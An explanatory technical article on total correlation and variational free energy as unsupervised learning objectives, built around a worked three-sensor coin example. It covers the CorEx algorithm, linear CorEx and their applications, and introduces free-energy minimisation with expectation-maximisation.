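# Total correlation and free energy as learning objectives for general intelligence

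## What do total correlation and free energy measure?

Total correlation and variational free energy are quantities from information theory and statistics that researchers have proposed as general objectives for machine learning. Total correlation measures how strongly a group of variables depend on one another. Variational free energy measures how poorly a model of the world, combined with a belief about hidden causes, accounts for an observation. A system can estimate either one from raw data without labels, which is why both have attracted people who want a single learning rule for any kind of data, including images, text and sensor readings.

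Unsupervised learning is learning without a teacher. Researchers hope that a system that does well on the right objective has found some of the structure behind its data, such as the objects behind the pixels or the topics behind the words. The system's representation is the set of variables it computes along the way and reuses for later tasks. Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. Variational free energy, which takes its name from nineteenth-century thermodynamics, entered machine learning in the early 1990s. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later based a theory of the brain on it, then extended the theory to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

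### A coin and three sensors

A small example can illustrate every definition with numbers. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. Three sensors read the coin, and each shows the wrong face 10% of the time, independently of the other two. A learner sees only the three readings, X₁, X₂ and X₃. The coin's face, Z, is a latent variable, a quantity the learner does not observe and must infer from the data.

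However long we watch the sensors, we can learn only the probabilities of the eight possible combinations of readings. Three heads has probability ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365, and so does three tails. Each of the six mixed combinations has probability 0.045.

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. Each sensor shows heads half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The three together have a joint entropy of about 2.27 bits. Entropy is also a code length. Hinton and Zemel (1994) explain in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* that, by Shannon's coding theorem, sending a value x takes −log p(x) bits if the sender and receiver agree on the probabilities in advance. Coding many values in one block comes arbitrarily close to this length.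 Sending the three readings separately therefore takes 3 bits per toss, while one joint code takes about 2.27.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂)

Any two sensors agree on 82% of tosses and share 0.32 bits. A single sensor shares more with the coin, 0.53 bits, because only one sensor's errors reduce the agreement.

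The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) is zero only when the distributions p and q are equal. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In coding terms, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data that follow p with a code designed for q.

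### Total correlation

Watanabe's quantity compares the uncertainty of the parts with the uncertainty of the whole:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

For the sensors this is 3 − 2.27, or about 0.73 bits, exactly what the joint code saved. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, also give it as a KL divergence:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = D( p(x₁, …, xₙ) ‖ p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ) )

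The distribution on the right is an imaginary one, in which every sensor keeps its own frequencies of heads and tails but has nothing to do with the others. All eight combinations would then have probability 1/8. The real sensors are unanimous 73% of the time instead of 25%, and putting the real and imaginary probabilities into the formula gives 0.73 bits again. (That the sensors are unanimous 73% of the time and have a total correlation of 0.73 bits is a coincidence.)

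Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only when all the variables are independent. In the documentation for the *Total Correlation* function in dit, a software library for information theory, two perfect copies of one fair bit have a total correlation of 1 bit, three copies have 2 bits, and so on. Three sensors reading the bit without error would therefore have a total correlation of 2 bits. An error rate of 10% would reduce this by almost two thirds, and an error rate of 50% would reduce it to zero.

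With two variables, total correlation is the same as mutual information. With three or more, it also includes dependence that doesn't appear in any pair. If two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent. But their entropies sum to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit for two perfect copies of a coin toss and an unrelated third toss, because total correlation measures the amount of dependence but not how it is arranged. The term is slightly misleading, since "correlation" in everyday statistics suggests a straight-line relation between pairs. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014) keeps Watanabe's term but suggests that "total dependence" would be a better modern description.

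What makes the quantity interesting for learning is its conditional form, which measures the dependence that remains once some other variable is known:

TC(X | Z) = Σ H(Xᵢ | Z) − H(X | Z)

Suppose the coin shows heads. The only uncertainty left about each sensor is whether it made an error, which is 0.47 bits. The errors are independent, so the joint uncertainty equals the sum of the three individual uncertainties, 1.41 bits, and the total correlation is zero. The sensors agree only because they all read the same coin. Ver Steeg and Galstyan measure how much Z explains by the drop from TC(X) to TC(X | Z), which is the full 0.73 bits when Z is the coin. Their method, CorEx (short for correlation explanation), searches for latent variables that maximize this drop.

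The conditional total correlation can be zero even when Z is not the cause. For example, it would be zero if Z were a written record of all three sensor readings, because knowing Z would leave no uncertainty about them. A learner therefore needs some limit on how much information Z can hold, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan set one by fixing the number of values Z can take.

### Surprise and variational free energy

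Total correlation is a property of the data's distribution. Free energy also requires a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over latent variables and observations that describes how the data could have arisen.

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

For the coin, p(z) is one half for each face, and p(x | z) describes three sensors that each copy the face with a 10% chance of error. Summing p(x, z) over z gives p(x), the probability of the observation under the model. The surprise of the observation is −log p(x), which is 1.45 bits for three heads and 4.47 bits for two heads and a tail.

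Averaged over many tosses, surprise under the correct model is 2.27 bits, the joint entropy, and no other model can achieve a lower average. A model that leaves out the coin and treats the sensors as three unrelated fair coins assigns every combination a surprise of 3 bits. The extra 0.73 bits, which result from ignoring the common cause, are the total correlation. The remaining 2.27 bits include 1.41 bits of noise private to the individual sensors, which average surprise includes but total correlation does not.

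Computing p(x) means summing over every possible value of the latent variables. The coin has two. A model of photographs may have more combinations of hidden causes than any computer could go through. Variational free energy avoids the sum by bringing in a belief q(z), any probability distribution over the latent variables that is convenient to work with:

F = average under q of [−log p(x, z)] − H(q)

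F is never smaller than the surprise. The excess is the KL divergence from q to the exact Bayesian posterior p(z | x), so the two are equal only when q matches that posterior. When the reading is two heads and a tail, the correct belief is 90% heads, which gives an F of 4.47 bits, equal to the surprise. A learner certain of heads would have an F of 4.63 bits, and one that thought heads and tails equally likely would have an F of 5.21 bits. Machine-learning papers often maximise −F, which is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

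F can fall because the belief improves while the model stays the same, or because the model improves and lowers the underlying surprise. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, call the first inference and the second learning, and point out that learning is harder. In plain terms, they describe F as "a measure of inaccuracy".

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) compares variational free energy, F, to squared error and notes that one could design many other error measures with their minimum in the same place. The practical advantage of F is that a learner can evaluate it without knowing the posterior it is trying to approximate. Saying that a system minimises variational free energy therefore means that its beliefs come to fit a given model, and what this implies about the system depends heavily on the model.

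### The free energy of physics

In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy is the most work that one can extract from a system held at constant temperature and volume:

F = E − TS

Here E is the system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Gottwald and Braun illustrate the formula with a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, their motion can drive a turbine, but if the same energy is spread over random motion, only part of it can become work. The term TS accounts for the rest.

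Both formulas subtract an entropy term from an average energy, and a Boltzmann distribution minimises both. This distribution makes the probability of a state proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is the temperature in units of energy. If we set the "energy" of a latent value z to −log p(x, z) and the temperature to 1, the Boltzmann distribution becomes the posterior p(z | x) given by Bayes' rule.

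| Thermodynamics | Variational inference |
|---|---|
| Microscopic state of the system | Value of the latent variable z |
| Energy of that state | −log p(x, z) |
| Temperature | Fixed at 1 |
| Boltzmann distribution | Exact posterior, p(z given x) |
| Free energy at equilibrium | Surprise, −log p(x) |

None of this requires physics. Suppose we know only that a loaded die averages two dots per throw. The highest-entropy distribution with that average is a Boltzmann distribution in which each face is about 0.53 times as likely as the face with one fewer dot. Gottwald and Braun use the same example to show that the physical formula is one instance of a general method for reasoning from incomplete measurements. They think the physical and statistical quantities share a name mainly because they have the same mathematical form.

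Thermodynamic and variational free energy involve uncertainty about different things. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013), thermodynamic entropy concerns the microscopic state of the system itself, whereas the information that matters in perception concerns how one system represents another. The two free energies can also move in opposite directions. *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* (2025) cites work by Friston and colleagues in which low variational free energy usually goes with high thermodynamic free energy.

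Some of the literature claims a deeper link between thermodynamic and variational free energy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) assigns thermodynamic free energy to an ensemble of particles and variational free energy to a single particle. It argues that at a steady state, the variational free energy of a particle's state determines its thermodynamic potential. Bayesian inference could then be a consequence of thermodynamics. Even if the argument holds, it applies to systems that have reached such a steady state. For a neural network in training, F depends on the model, the belief and the data, so it would be the same on a computer that used twice the electricity.

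### Why expect to learn without labels?

The learner is never told how the coin landed, but it can use the dependence among the sensors' readings in place of labels. One sensor alone would teach it nothing, because its readings look like any other run of fair tosses. But if two sensors agree 82% of the time, and the learner assumes they have a common cause and equal, independent error rates, it can infer an error rate of 10%. An error rate of 90% with heads and tails swapped fits equally well, so the learner can't tell from the readings which face is which.

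Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, thought that brains learn from dependence of this sort. He presented an early statement of the idea, *Sensory mechanisms, the reduction of redundancy, and intelligence* (1959), at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already published a similar proposal in 1954, and Watanabe was arguing at about the same time that redundancy matters for inductive reasoning. In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) later asked how a brain could use the many sensations that arrive without reward or punishment. He answered that redundancy supplies the knowledge in the brain's working models, including a model of "what usually happens" against which anything unexpected stands out.

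Redundancy, in Shannon's sense, is the gap between the most information that a set of signals could carry and the amount they do carry. Barlow split it into a manifest part, which comes from some symbols being more common than others, and a hidden part, which comes from how symbols combine. Counting symbols is enough to find the manifest part. Total correlation measures the hidden part, which is harder to find and more valuable. The coin's sensors have no manifest redundancy, because each shows heads half the time, so all 0.73 bits of their redundancy are hidden.

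Barlow's early version held that the brain recodes its input to remove redundancy. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew that claim. The two human optic nerves carry signals from about two million cells, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, which is hard to reconcile with compression. Tightly compressed codes also make it hard to count how often a particular thing occurs, because every neuron helps represent many different things, and the brain needs such counts to estimate probabilities. Barlow concluded that it is "knowledge and recognition of the redundancy, not its reduction, that matters", and connected this with statistical methods that look for hidden factors behind data. This correction is relevant to both objectives because finding the dependence in the data and storing the data in the fewest bits are different goals,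 and a method can serve one better than the other.

The free-energy tradition starts from Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perception is a form of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, he regarded sensations as signs of objects rather than copies of them, and thought that people learn to read these signs through "unconscious inferences". In one of his examples, you put two fingers on a table with a grain of sand under each, and judge that there are two grains. If you put the fingers together with a single grain between them, the same two nerves may respond in the same way, but you judge that there is one grain because you know where your fingers are. In modern terms, the number of grains is a latent variable, and the generative model includes the position of the hand.

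Helmholtz also introduced free energy into thermodynamics, but never connected it with perception. Gottwald and Braun credit that connection to *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995), which described a neural network with one pathway from inputs to hidden causes and another from causes to simulated inputs. Two members of that group, Hinton and Zemel, had trained a network on a free energy the year before.

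### Three meanings of "free energy"

Much of the confusion about free energy comes from using the same term for a training loss, a principle about living systems, and a method for building agents.

The training loss is the F defined above, which an engineer minimises by adjusting a network's weights. Hinton and Zemel arrived at it by asking how to describe data in as few bits as possible, and remarked that the result "has exactly the form of Helmholtz free energy". They tried it on 200 small images of curves. Their network could describe new images of the same kind in about 25 bits each, compared with about 40 for a simpler method that had to choose one code from a single list. The variational autoencoder, a later and much more widely used design, minimises the same quantity. Engineers can test whether the loss is a good one by training networks and looking at what they learn.

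The free energy principle is a claim about how things behave without being engineered to, and it does not include a training procedure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, anything that is separate from its surroundings but coupled to them will look to an outside observer as if it carried information about them, and one can describe its changes over time as minimising variational free energy. The principle grew out of Friston's use of the Helmholtz machine's free energy to interpret responses in the cortex.

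Active inference is a method for modelling or building agents. These agents perceive by minimising variational free energy and choose actions by minimising expected free energy, a related score for plans that takes into account observations the agent has not yet made. Choosing actions also requires goals, which a model of what is likely does not by itself contain. Mann and colleagues point out that active inference supplies these in an unusual way, by using the same probability distribution to represent both what the agent expects and what it prefers.

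Authors do not always distinguish the free energy principle from active inference. Gottwald and Braun give "active inference" as another name for what the principle has become, while Mann and colleagues treat the principle as the best-known tenet of active inference. Mann and colleagues also find mathematical, empirical and general claims in this literature, and note that authors often use one kind to justify another. Such justifications need checking. A variational autoencoder that compresses faces well is not evidence that cells minimise free energy, and a proof that every persisting thing can be described as minimising it would not make an active-inference robot better at crossing a room.

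## How does total correlation explanation learn a representation?

CorEx computes its latent variables, or factors, from the data. In the coin example, the learner never sees the coin's face, Z, so its factor has to be a different variable, Y, which it computes from the three readings.

### The objective

A rule p(y | x) defines a factor by giving the probability of each label y for each possible observation x. The rule can be deterministic, such as a majority vote of the sensors, or it can leave some labels to chance. Ver Steeg and Galstyan fix the number of labels and look for the rule that maximises the drop in total correlation:

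TC(X; Y) = TC(X) − TC(X | Y)

Writing both terms as entropies and regrouping them gives a more useful form:

TC(X; Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) − I(X; Y)

The sum adds the information each variable shares with Y on its own, and the last term is the information all the variables together share with Y. If three sensors carry the same piece of information, the sum counts it three times and the last term counts it once. The objective therefore rewards information that several variables share. Recording noise found in only one sensor adds equally to both terms, so it doesn't increase the objective.

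For the coin, the best two-label rule draws Y from the Bayesian posterior. It labels three heads "heads" 99.9% of the time, and two heads and a tail "heads" 90% of the time. Y then has the same statistical relationship to the sensors as the coin does. Each sensor shares 0.53 bits with Y, for a sum of 1.59 bits, but the three together share only 0.86 bits with Y. The difference, 0.73 bits, is all of the sensors' total correlation.

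### The algorithm

Searching directly for the best rule is hopeless for all but the smallest problems. Fifty yes-or-no variables have more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations, and a rule needs a probability for each one. But Ver Steeg and Galstyan showed that the best rule must have a simple form:

p(y | x) = p(y) / c(x) × Π [p(y | xᵢ) / p(y)]

Here Π means "multiply over all the variables", and c(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each variable raises or lowers the probability of a label according to how often that label occurs with the variable's current value.

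The formula is circular, since p(y | xᵢ) depends on the labels and the labels depend on p(y | xᵢ). The algorithm gets around this by starting from random labels and improving them in rounds. When there are several factors, it also keeps a weight αᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for how much variable i counts towards factor j. A round has four steps:

1. Estimate the marginals. Average the current labels over all samples to get p(yⱼ), and over the samples in which Xᵢ has a particular value to get p(yⱼ | xᵢ).
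2. From these averages, compute the mutual information between every variable and every factor.
3. Update the weights. For each variable, move α part of the way (30% in the original experiments) towards 1 for the factor that shares the most information with it, and towards something lower for the others. The contrast sharpens as the factors learn, so each variable ends up with essentially one factor.
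4. Relabel every sample using the formula, with each variable's term raised to the power α.

We can follow this in the coin example, with one factor, all weights at 1 and unlimited tosses. Suppose the random starting labels agree with each sensor 55% of the time. Over the next five rounds, agreement rises to 61%, 73%, 85%, 89% and 90%. The labels improve because unanimous readings are common and count in the formula as stronger evidence than any single reading. The final 90% is the sensors' true reliability, which the learner has found without seeing the coin. If the starting labels had agreed 45% of the time, the same thing would have happened with heads and tails swapped.

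The cost is linear in the number of variables. With n variables, m factors and N samples, a round takes on the order of m × n × N operations, so twice as many variables means twice the work. A method that compares every pair of variables would need four times the work. CorEx avoids this because it only ever compares a variable with a factor, and because it needs labels only for the samples it has seen and not for every possible combination. The number of samples needed to estimate one marginal to a given accuracy also doesn't depend on how many other variables there are. (Estimating the total correlation of the whole data set is much harder.)

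The algorithm may not find the best factors. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* proves that, with the weights held fixed, no round lowers the objective. The objective also can't exceed TC(X), so it converges, but possibly at a poor solution. For example, if Y starts as an exact copy of the first sensor, the formula leaves it unchanged, and it explains 0.64 bits instead of 0.73. A tiny disagreement between Y and the sensor is enough to escape this solution, because the disagreement roughly doubles each round, but larger problems can have local optima that small changes do not escape. Updating the weights can also lower the objective, so in that paper the algorithm stops after ten rounds without improvement.

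### Several factors and several layers

Most data have more than one source of dependence. The 2014 version of CorEx sorts the variables into non-overlapping groups, gives each group a factor, and adds up the total correlation that the factors explain. The user chooses the number of factors, but choosing too many does little harm. In one demonstration, Ver Steeg and Galstyan used ten factors on data with five clusters. By the fiftieth round, CorEx had recovered the clusters exactly. The spare factors explained nothing and were easy to discard.

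A later form of the objective treats the factors jointly. Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, writes it as:

minimise TC(X | Y) + TC(Y)

The first term is the dependence among the data variables that the factors don't explain, and the second is the dependence among the factors. The factors are computed from the data, but if both terms reach zero, the same joint distribution also describes independent factors that generate the data. The factors Y are then possible hidden causes of the data, but not necessarily the real ones, since other causes could produce the same distribution.

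If each factor is computed separately from the data, total correlation splits into three parts:

TC(X) = TC_L(X; Y) + TC(X | Y) + TC(Y)

where TC_L(X; Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ; X)

The data determine TC(X), so reducing TC(X | Y) + TC(Y) increases TC_L by the same amount. Neither TC(X | Y) nor TC(Y) can be negative, so TC_L is also a lower bound on TC(X).

The term TC(Y) is what makes further layers worthwhile. Suppose a second coin has three sensors of its own, and the two coins match more often than chance. The first layer would learn one factor for each coin, and these factors would still depend on each other. CorEx can treat them as new data and learn a factor that explains why they match. Each layer then adds its own term to the bound:

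TC(X) ≥ TC_L(X; Y¹) + TC_L(Y¹; Y²) + …

When a new layer adds almost nothing to the bound, the factors below it are close to independent and there is no reason to add more layers. The bound takes little extra computation, because each factor's contribution is the average of log c(x), which the algorithm has to calculate anyway. For the coin, c is 2.92 when all the sensors agree and 0.36 otherwise, and the average of log₂ c is 0.73 bits.

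*Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations* tested the bound on four hidden bits, each with 100 noisy copies. The bound came within 1% of the true total correlation in three rounds, using 100 samples with the columns shuffled.

As a shortcut, each layer passes the next one only the most likely label for each sample, not its probability, which loses some information. With three sensors, this turns the best factor into a majority vote, which explains 0.69 bits. The loss shrinks as the number of variables per factor grows, because the labels become nearly certain.

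### How the objective differs from its relatives

Several older learning rules use the same ingredients. In this table, based on Ver Steeg's comparison, T is a label a person has supplied and β sets how much that label matters.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| InfoMax | Maximise I(Y; X) |
| Information bottleneck | Minimise I(Y; X) − β I(Y; T) |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Minimise TC(Y) |
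| CorEx, one layer | Minimise TC(X given Y) + TC(Y) |
| The same, rearranged | Minimise Σⱼ I(Yⱼ; X) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) |

InfoMax, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988, keeps as much information about the data as possible. Ver Steeg objects that memorising the data would maximise that information, so InfoMax depends on the limits placed on Y. Even limiting Y to two values may not help, because a copy of the first sensor, a majority vote, and a label for whether the number of heads is odd all share exactly 1 bit with the readings, so InfoMax rates them equally. Their CorEx scores are 0.64, 0.69 and −0.04 bits, respectively. The last score is negative because knowing that label makes the sensors slightly more dependent on each other.

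The information bottleneck instead compresses the data as much as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label T. The rearranged form of CorEx does much the same, but uses each observed variable in turn as the label, so Ver Steeg regards CorEx as an unsupervised version of the bottleneck.

ICA looks for outputs that are independent of one another. Constant outputs are independent too, so ICA also has to restrict the transformation, usually to one that can be inverted. ICA is still an active field, and *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) trains a neural network to make its outputs independent. ICA is close to Barlow's early view that the brain removes redundancy, while CorEx is closer to his later view that it should recognise redundancy. The difference matters in practice when the hidden causes are correlated,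 because ICA assumes they aren't, whereas CorEx can leave the correlation for a higher layer to explain.

### Tests of the original method

Ver Steeg and Galstyan first tested CorEx on synthetic data with a known structure. A root variable was loosely tied to eight hidden factors, and each factor had a group of observed variables below it. In a typical sample, only about two variables per group showed their factor's value and the rest were blank, so no single variable was very informative. The task was to sort the observed variables into their groups. Most clustering methods did fairly well with few variables, but only CorEx kept recovering the groups as the number grew.

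The comparison left out the methods designed for hidden trees, which require computation that grows with at least the square of the number of variables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2017) included one of these methods in a later test on similar data, in *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*. It clearly won when there were few variables, and their own newer method overtook it only when there were many. The advantage of CorEx is therefore mostly in handling large numbers of variables.

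CorEx's most striking result on real data came from a personality survey. About ten thousand people rated how much they agreed with fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party", which psychologists had written to measure the Big Five personality traits. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that matched those traits exactly, without being told how many groups to find. None of the other methods matched the traits exactly, even though they were given the number of groups. ICA came closest, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan think it fell short because traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated. The result shows that CorEx can recover a structure that the survey's designers built in, which is easier than finding one that nobody intended.

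The DNA data, which had no such design behind them, covered 952 people from around the world and 4,170 genetic variables, each a position where people's DNA commonly differs. One first-layer factor identified the people from Oceania perfectly, and others identified Native Americans, sub-Saharan Africans and gender almost perfectly. The second layer grouped people into broader regions. CorEx did not use the demographic labels, but the researchers needed them afterwards to interpret the factors.

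The fourth test used 18,846 posts from twenty internet newsgroups, reduced to the ten thousand most common words. CorEx learned 326 first-layer factors. One had 90% precision for the cryptography newsgroup and caught 55% of its posts, and another was active only for posts selling comic books. Three factors perfectly matched individual authors, who ended their posts with long quotations that the researchers had failed to remove when stripping out signatures. Signatures are highly redundant, so CorEx was meeting its objective by finding them, but this shows that the strongest dependence in a data set may not be the one people care about.

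Ver Steeg and Galstyan predicted, however, that CorEx would do relatively poorly on images because it lacks the assumptions built into neural networks for vision, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. A later neural version of CorEx can use these networks.

### Linear CorEx

The original method works with discrete labels. Ver Steeg and Galstyan introduced linear CorEx for continuous measurements in 2017, and *Fast structure learning with modular regularization* (Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) presented a revised version. Each factor is a weighted sum of the observed variables plus noise. The method assumes that the data are Gaussian, meaning they follow a multi-dimensional bell curve. It minimises TC(X | Z) + TC(Z) plus a penalty that favours modular solutions, in which each observed variable depends on only one factor.

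Under the Gaussian assumption, the objective can be computed from correlations between variables and factors, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of variables. The assumption may be less restrictive than it seems. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019), which extends the method to data that change over time, points to experiments in which linear CorEx also works on non-Gaussian data.

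Learning usually gets harder as variables are added, but with modular structure, more variables can make learning easier. Ver Steeg and colleagues call this a "blessing of dimensionality". If the number of factors stays the same, each new variable is another measurement of one of the same factors. They generated 300 samples from 64 factors, with noise ten times as strong as the signal, and gradually increased the number of observed variables. According to their theory, no method could reliably recover the groups with fewer than 576 variables. Only linear CorEx approached perfect recovery as the number grew, and it kept improving even when they broke its assumptions by correlating the factors or making some variables depend on a second factor.

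They also used the method to estimate covariance matrices, tables of how strongly each pair of variables varies together. This is hard when samples are scarce, as they are for stocks. The 1,491 American stocks they studied form more than a million pairs, and prices from years ago may no longer be relevant. They scored each fitted model by how probable it made new data. Linear CorEx consistently did best on the stocks. Across 51 public data sets, all with fewer samples than variables, it scored best on 32, while Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a much simpler method from 2004, scored best on 18. One competing method may have scored worse because the researchers had to restrict its settings to make it run in reasonable time.

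The largest test was a brain scan of one person at rest, with 518 images of 148,262 points each. A full covariance matrix would cover about 11 billion distinct pairs of points. Linear CorEx fitted 100 factors, one of which matched a network of regions that earlier research had linked to reasoning. Others covered a compact area on one side of the brain, or the same area on both sides. These findings are plausible, but they come from a single session, and training was unstable until the researchers blurred the images slightly.

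Like the original CorEx, linear CorEx can get stuck in a local optimum. The researchers were surprised that it did worse on strong, clean correlations than on weak, noisy ones. To address this, they added noise to the data at the start of training and removed it in stages. They also warn that a preference for modular factors won't suit every domain.

### What people use it for

CorEx is used mostly in biology, neuroscience and text analysis. *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation*, an early example, applied it to gene activity in tumours, using 200 first-layer factors that could each take three values. Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022) used it to map dependence among 116 brain regions in *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*. They first tested it on six artificial variables, three linked and three independent.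 CorEx scored 0.83 out of 1 for grouping them correctly, compared with 0.17 to 0.33 for methods based on pairs, but six variables are too few to show much about how it performs on a whole brain.

In recent systems, CorEx is usually one component among several. *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a language model. A user describes a goal, such as finding out what kinds of films people like. The language model reads each document and proposes relevant properties, a second model estimates which properties apply to which documents, and linear CorEx groups the properties that tend to occur together. The researchers tested the system on conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The right film was among its top twenty suggestions 21% to 24% of the time, depending on the version. A topic finder that relied on a language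 model alone scored less than 4%, but the simplest baseline, "Majority", scored 21%. The stronger evidence is that human judges preferred the system's factors 1.8 times as often as those of the best alternative.

Liao and Zhao (2026), in *STED*, treat cells as documents and genes as words, and use the resulting topics to estimate the mix of cell types in a tissue sample. Their software can find topics with CorEx, with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, a standard topic model), or with a method built on a neural network. They tested it on artificial mixtures whose composition they knew. Without any hints about marker genes, the correlation between the estimated and true proportions was:

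| Data set | CorEx | LDA | Neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood, main cell types | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| Human blood, subtypes | 0.968 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Human small intestine | 0.928 | 0.781 | 0.923 |
| Mouse brain | 0.913 | 0.900 | not reported |

CorEx did better in every comparison, though only slightly in two. Liao and Zhao note that both CorEx and LDA are sensitive to their random starting point and to the number of topics. They chose among CorEx runs by how much total correlation each explained, which is a practical way to deal with local optima.

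The measure can also be useful without the algorithm. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) trains variational autoencoders on models of interacting particles, then computes the total correlation that remains once the latent variables are known, which measures the dependence that the autoencoder did not capture.

These projects all use CorEx for data analysis. The columns of the table already represent meaningful variables, such as survey answers, genes or brain regions, and a researcher or another program determines how to use the factors. None of the projects uses CorEx to control an agent or as the main learning rule of a general-purpose system.

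### Dependence that no pair reveals

CorEx does well when many variables repeat the same information, but it can fail badly when none do. In the earlier example, X₁ and X₂ are fair coins and X₃ records whether they match. If X₃ is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, it is their exclusive-or (XOR). The four possible combinations, 000, 011, 101 and 110, each have probability ¼. The three variables have a total correlation of 1 bit, although no pair is dependent. Li and colleagues call this kind of dependence synergy, in contrast to redundancy.

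A factor with four values can explain the whole bit of total correlation by recording which combination occurred. If one value of the factor could occur with two combinations, such as 000 and 011, then X₂ and X₃ would always be equal given that value, and so still dependent. A complete explanation therefore has to record the data in full, which takes 2 bits to explain 1 bit of total correlation.

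A factor with two values explains little of the total correlation. If Y copies one of the variables, it explains none. If Y marks the cases in which all three variables are zero, it shares 0.31 bits with each variable and 0.81 bits with the three together, so it explains 3 × 0.311 − 0.811, or about 0.12 bits. CorEx's relabelling formula would raise the 0.12 bits to only about 0.17 by leaving some of the all-zero cases unmarked at random.

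Two factors with two values each could in principle explain all the dependence in the XOR triple if Y₁ copied X₁ and Y₂ copied X₂. The factors are independent, and together they determine all three variables, so TC(X | Y) + TC(Y) is zero, the best possible score. However, the algorithm doesn't compute this score exactly. Y₁ and Y₂ jointly share 1 bit with X₃, but the algorithm estimates this from what each factor shares with X₃ separately, which is zero. It therefore rates this perfect solution no better than learning nothing. Linear CorEx does no better, because it relies on pairwise correlations and so can't distinguish the XOR triple from three unrelated coin tosses.

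## How does minimising free energy learn a representation?

CorEx does not detect the dependence in the exclusive-or triple because it relates each factor to each variable separately. Free energy reflects that dependence if the model can represent it. A model that contains the exclusive-or rule has an average surprise of 2 bits, while a model of three unrelated coins has 3. But using free energy requires someone to choose the form of a generative model, and the learner then has to fit both the model and its beliefs about the latent variables.

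### The bound and its two readings

The definition of free energy fits on one line:

F = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(x, z)]

There are two ways to split the joint probability p(x, z). Writing it as p(x) p(z | x) gives:

F = −log p(x) + D( q(z) ‖ p(z | x) )

This is the reading given earlier, the surprise plus the error of the belief. Writing the joint probability as p(z) p(x | z) instead gives:

F = average under q of [−log p(x | z)] + D( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

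The first term is the reconstruction error, which is high when the latent values the learner considers likely predict the observation badly. The second term measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, p(z). *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the same split for an exact posterior and calls the two parts accuracy and complexity. The first version of F shows why lowering F improves the belief, and a learner can compute the second version.

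Suppose the coin's three sensors read 1, 1, 0, where 1 means heads. The surprise of this reading is 3.10 nats, the same amount as the 4.47 bits given earlier. (Machine-learning papers usually use nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

| Belief in heads | Reconstruction error | Cost of leaving the prior | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.61 | 0 | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 3.10 | 0 |
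| 1.0 | 2.51 | 0.69 | 3.21 | 0.11 |

The correct belief, 0.9, has the lowest total. A belief of 0.5 has zero divergence from the prior, because it is the prior, but it predicts the reading poorly. Certainty predicts the reading best, but its larger divergence from the prior makes its total higher than that of 0.9. The total in the first row exceeds the minimum by 0.51 nats, which is the KL divergence from a belief of 0.5 to a belief of 0.9.

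### Improving the model

So far the learner has known the sensors' error rate. Suppose instead that it starts by guessing 30%. It can then alternate between two steps. First it uses its current model to compute the best belief about the coin for each reading. Then it holds those beliefs fixed and sets the error rate to the share of readings that were wrong according to those beliefs. Neither step can raise the average free energy. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

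With unlimited tosses, the estimated error rate falls from 30% to 17%, then 11.2%, then 10.1%, and soon settles at 10%. The average free energy falls from 1.84 nats to 1.62, then 1.575, then 1.573, which is the joint entropy of the sensors and therefore the lowest possible value. Some readings still become more surprising. The surprise of 1, 1, 0 rises from 2.25 to 3.10 nats, while that of three heads falls from 1.69 to 1.01. The average still falls because unanimous readings are much more common.

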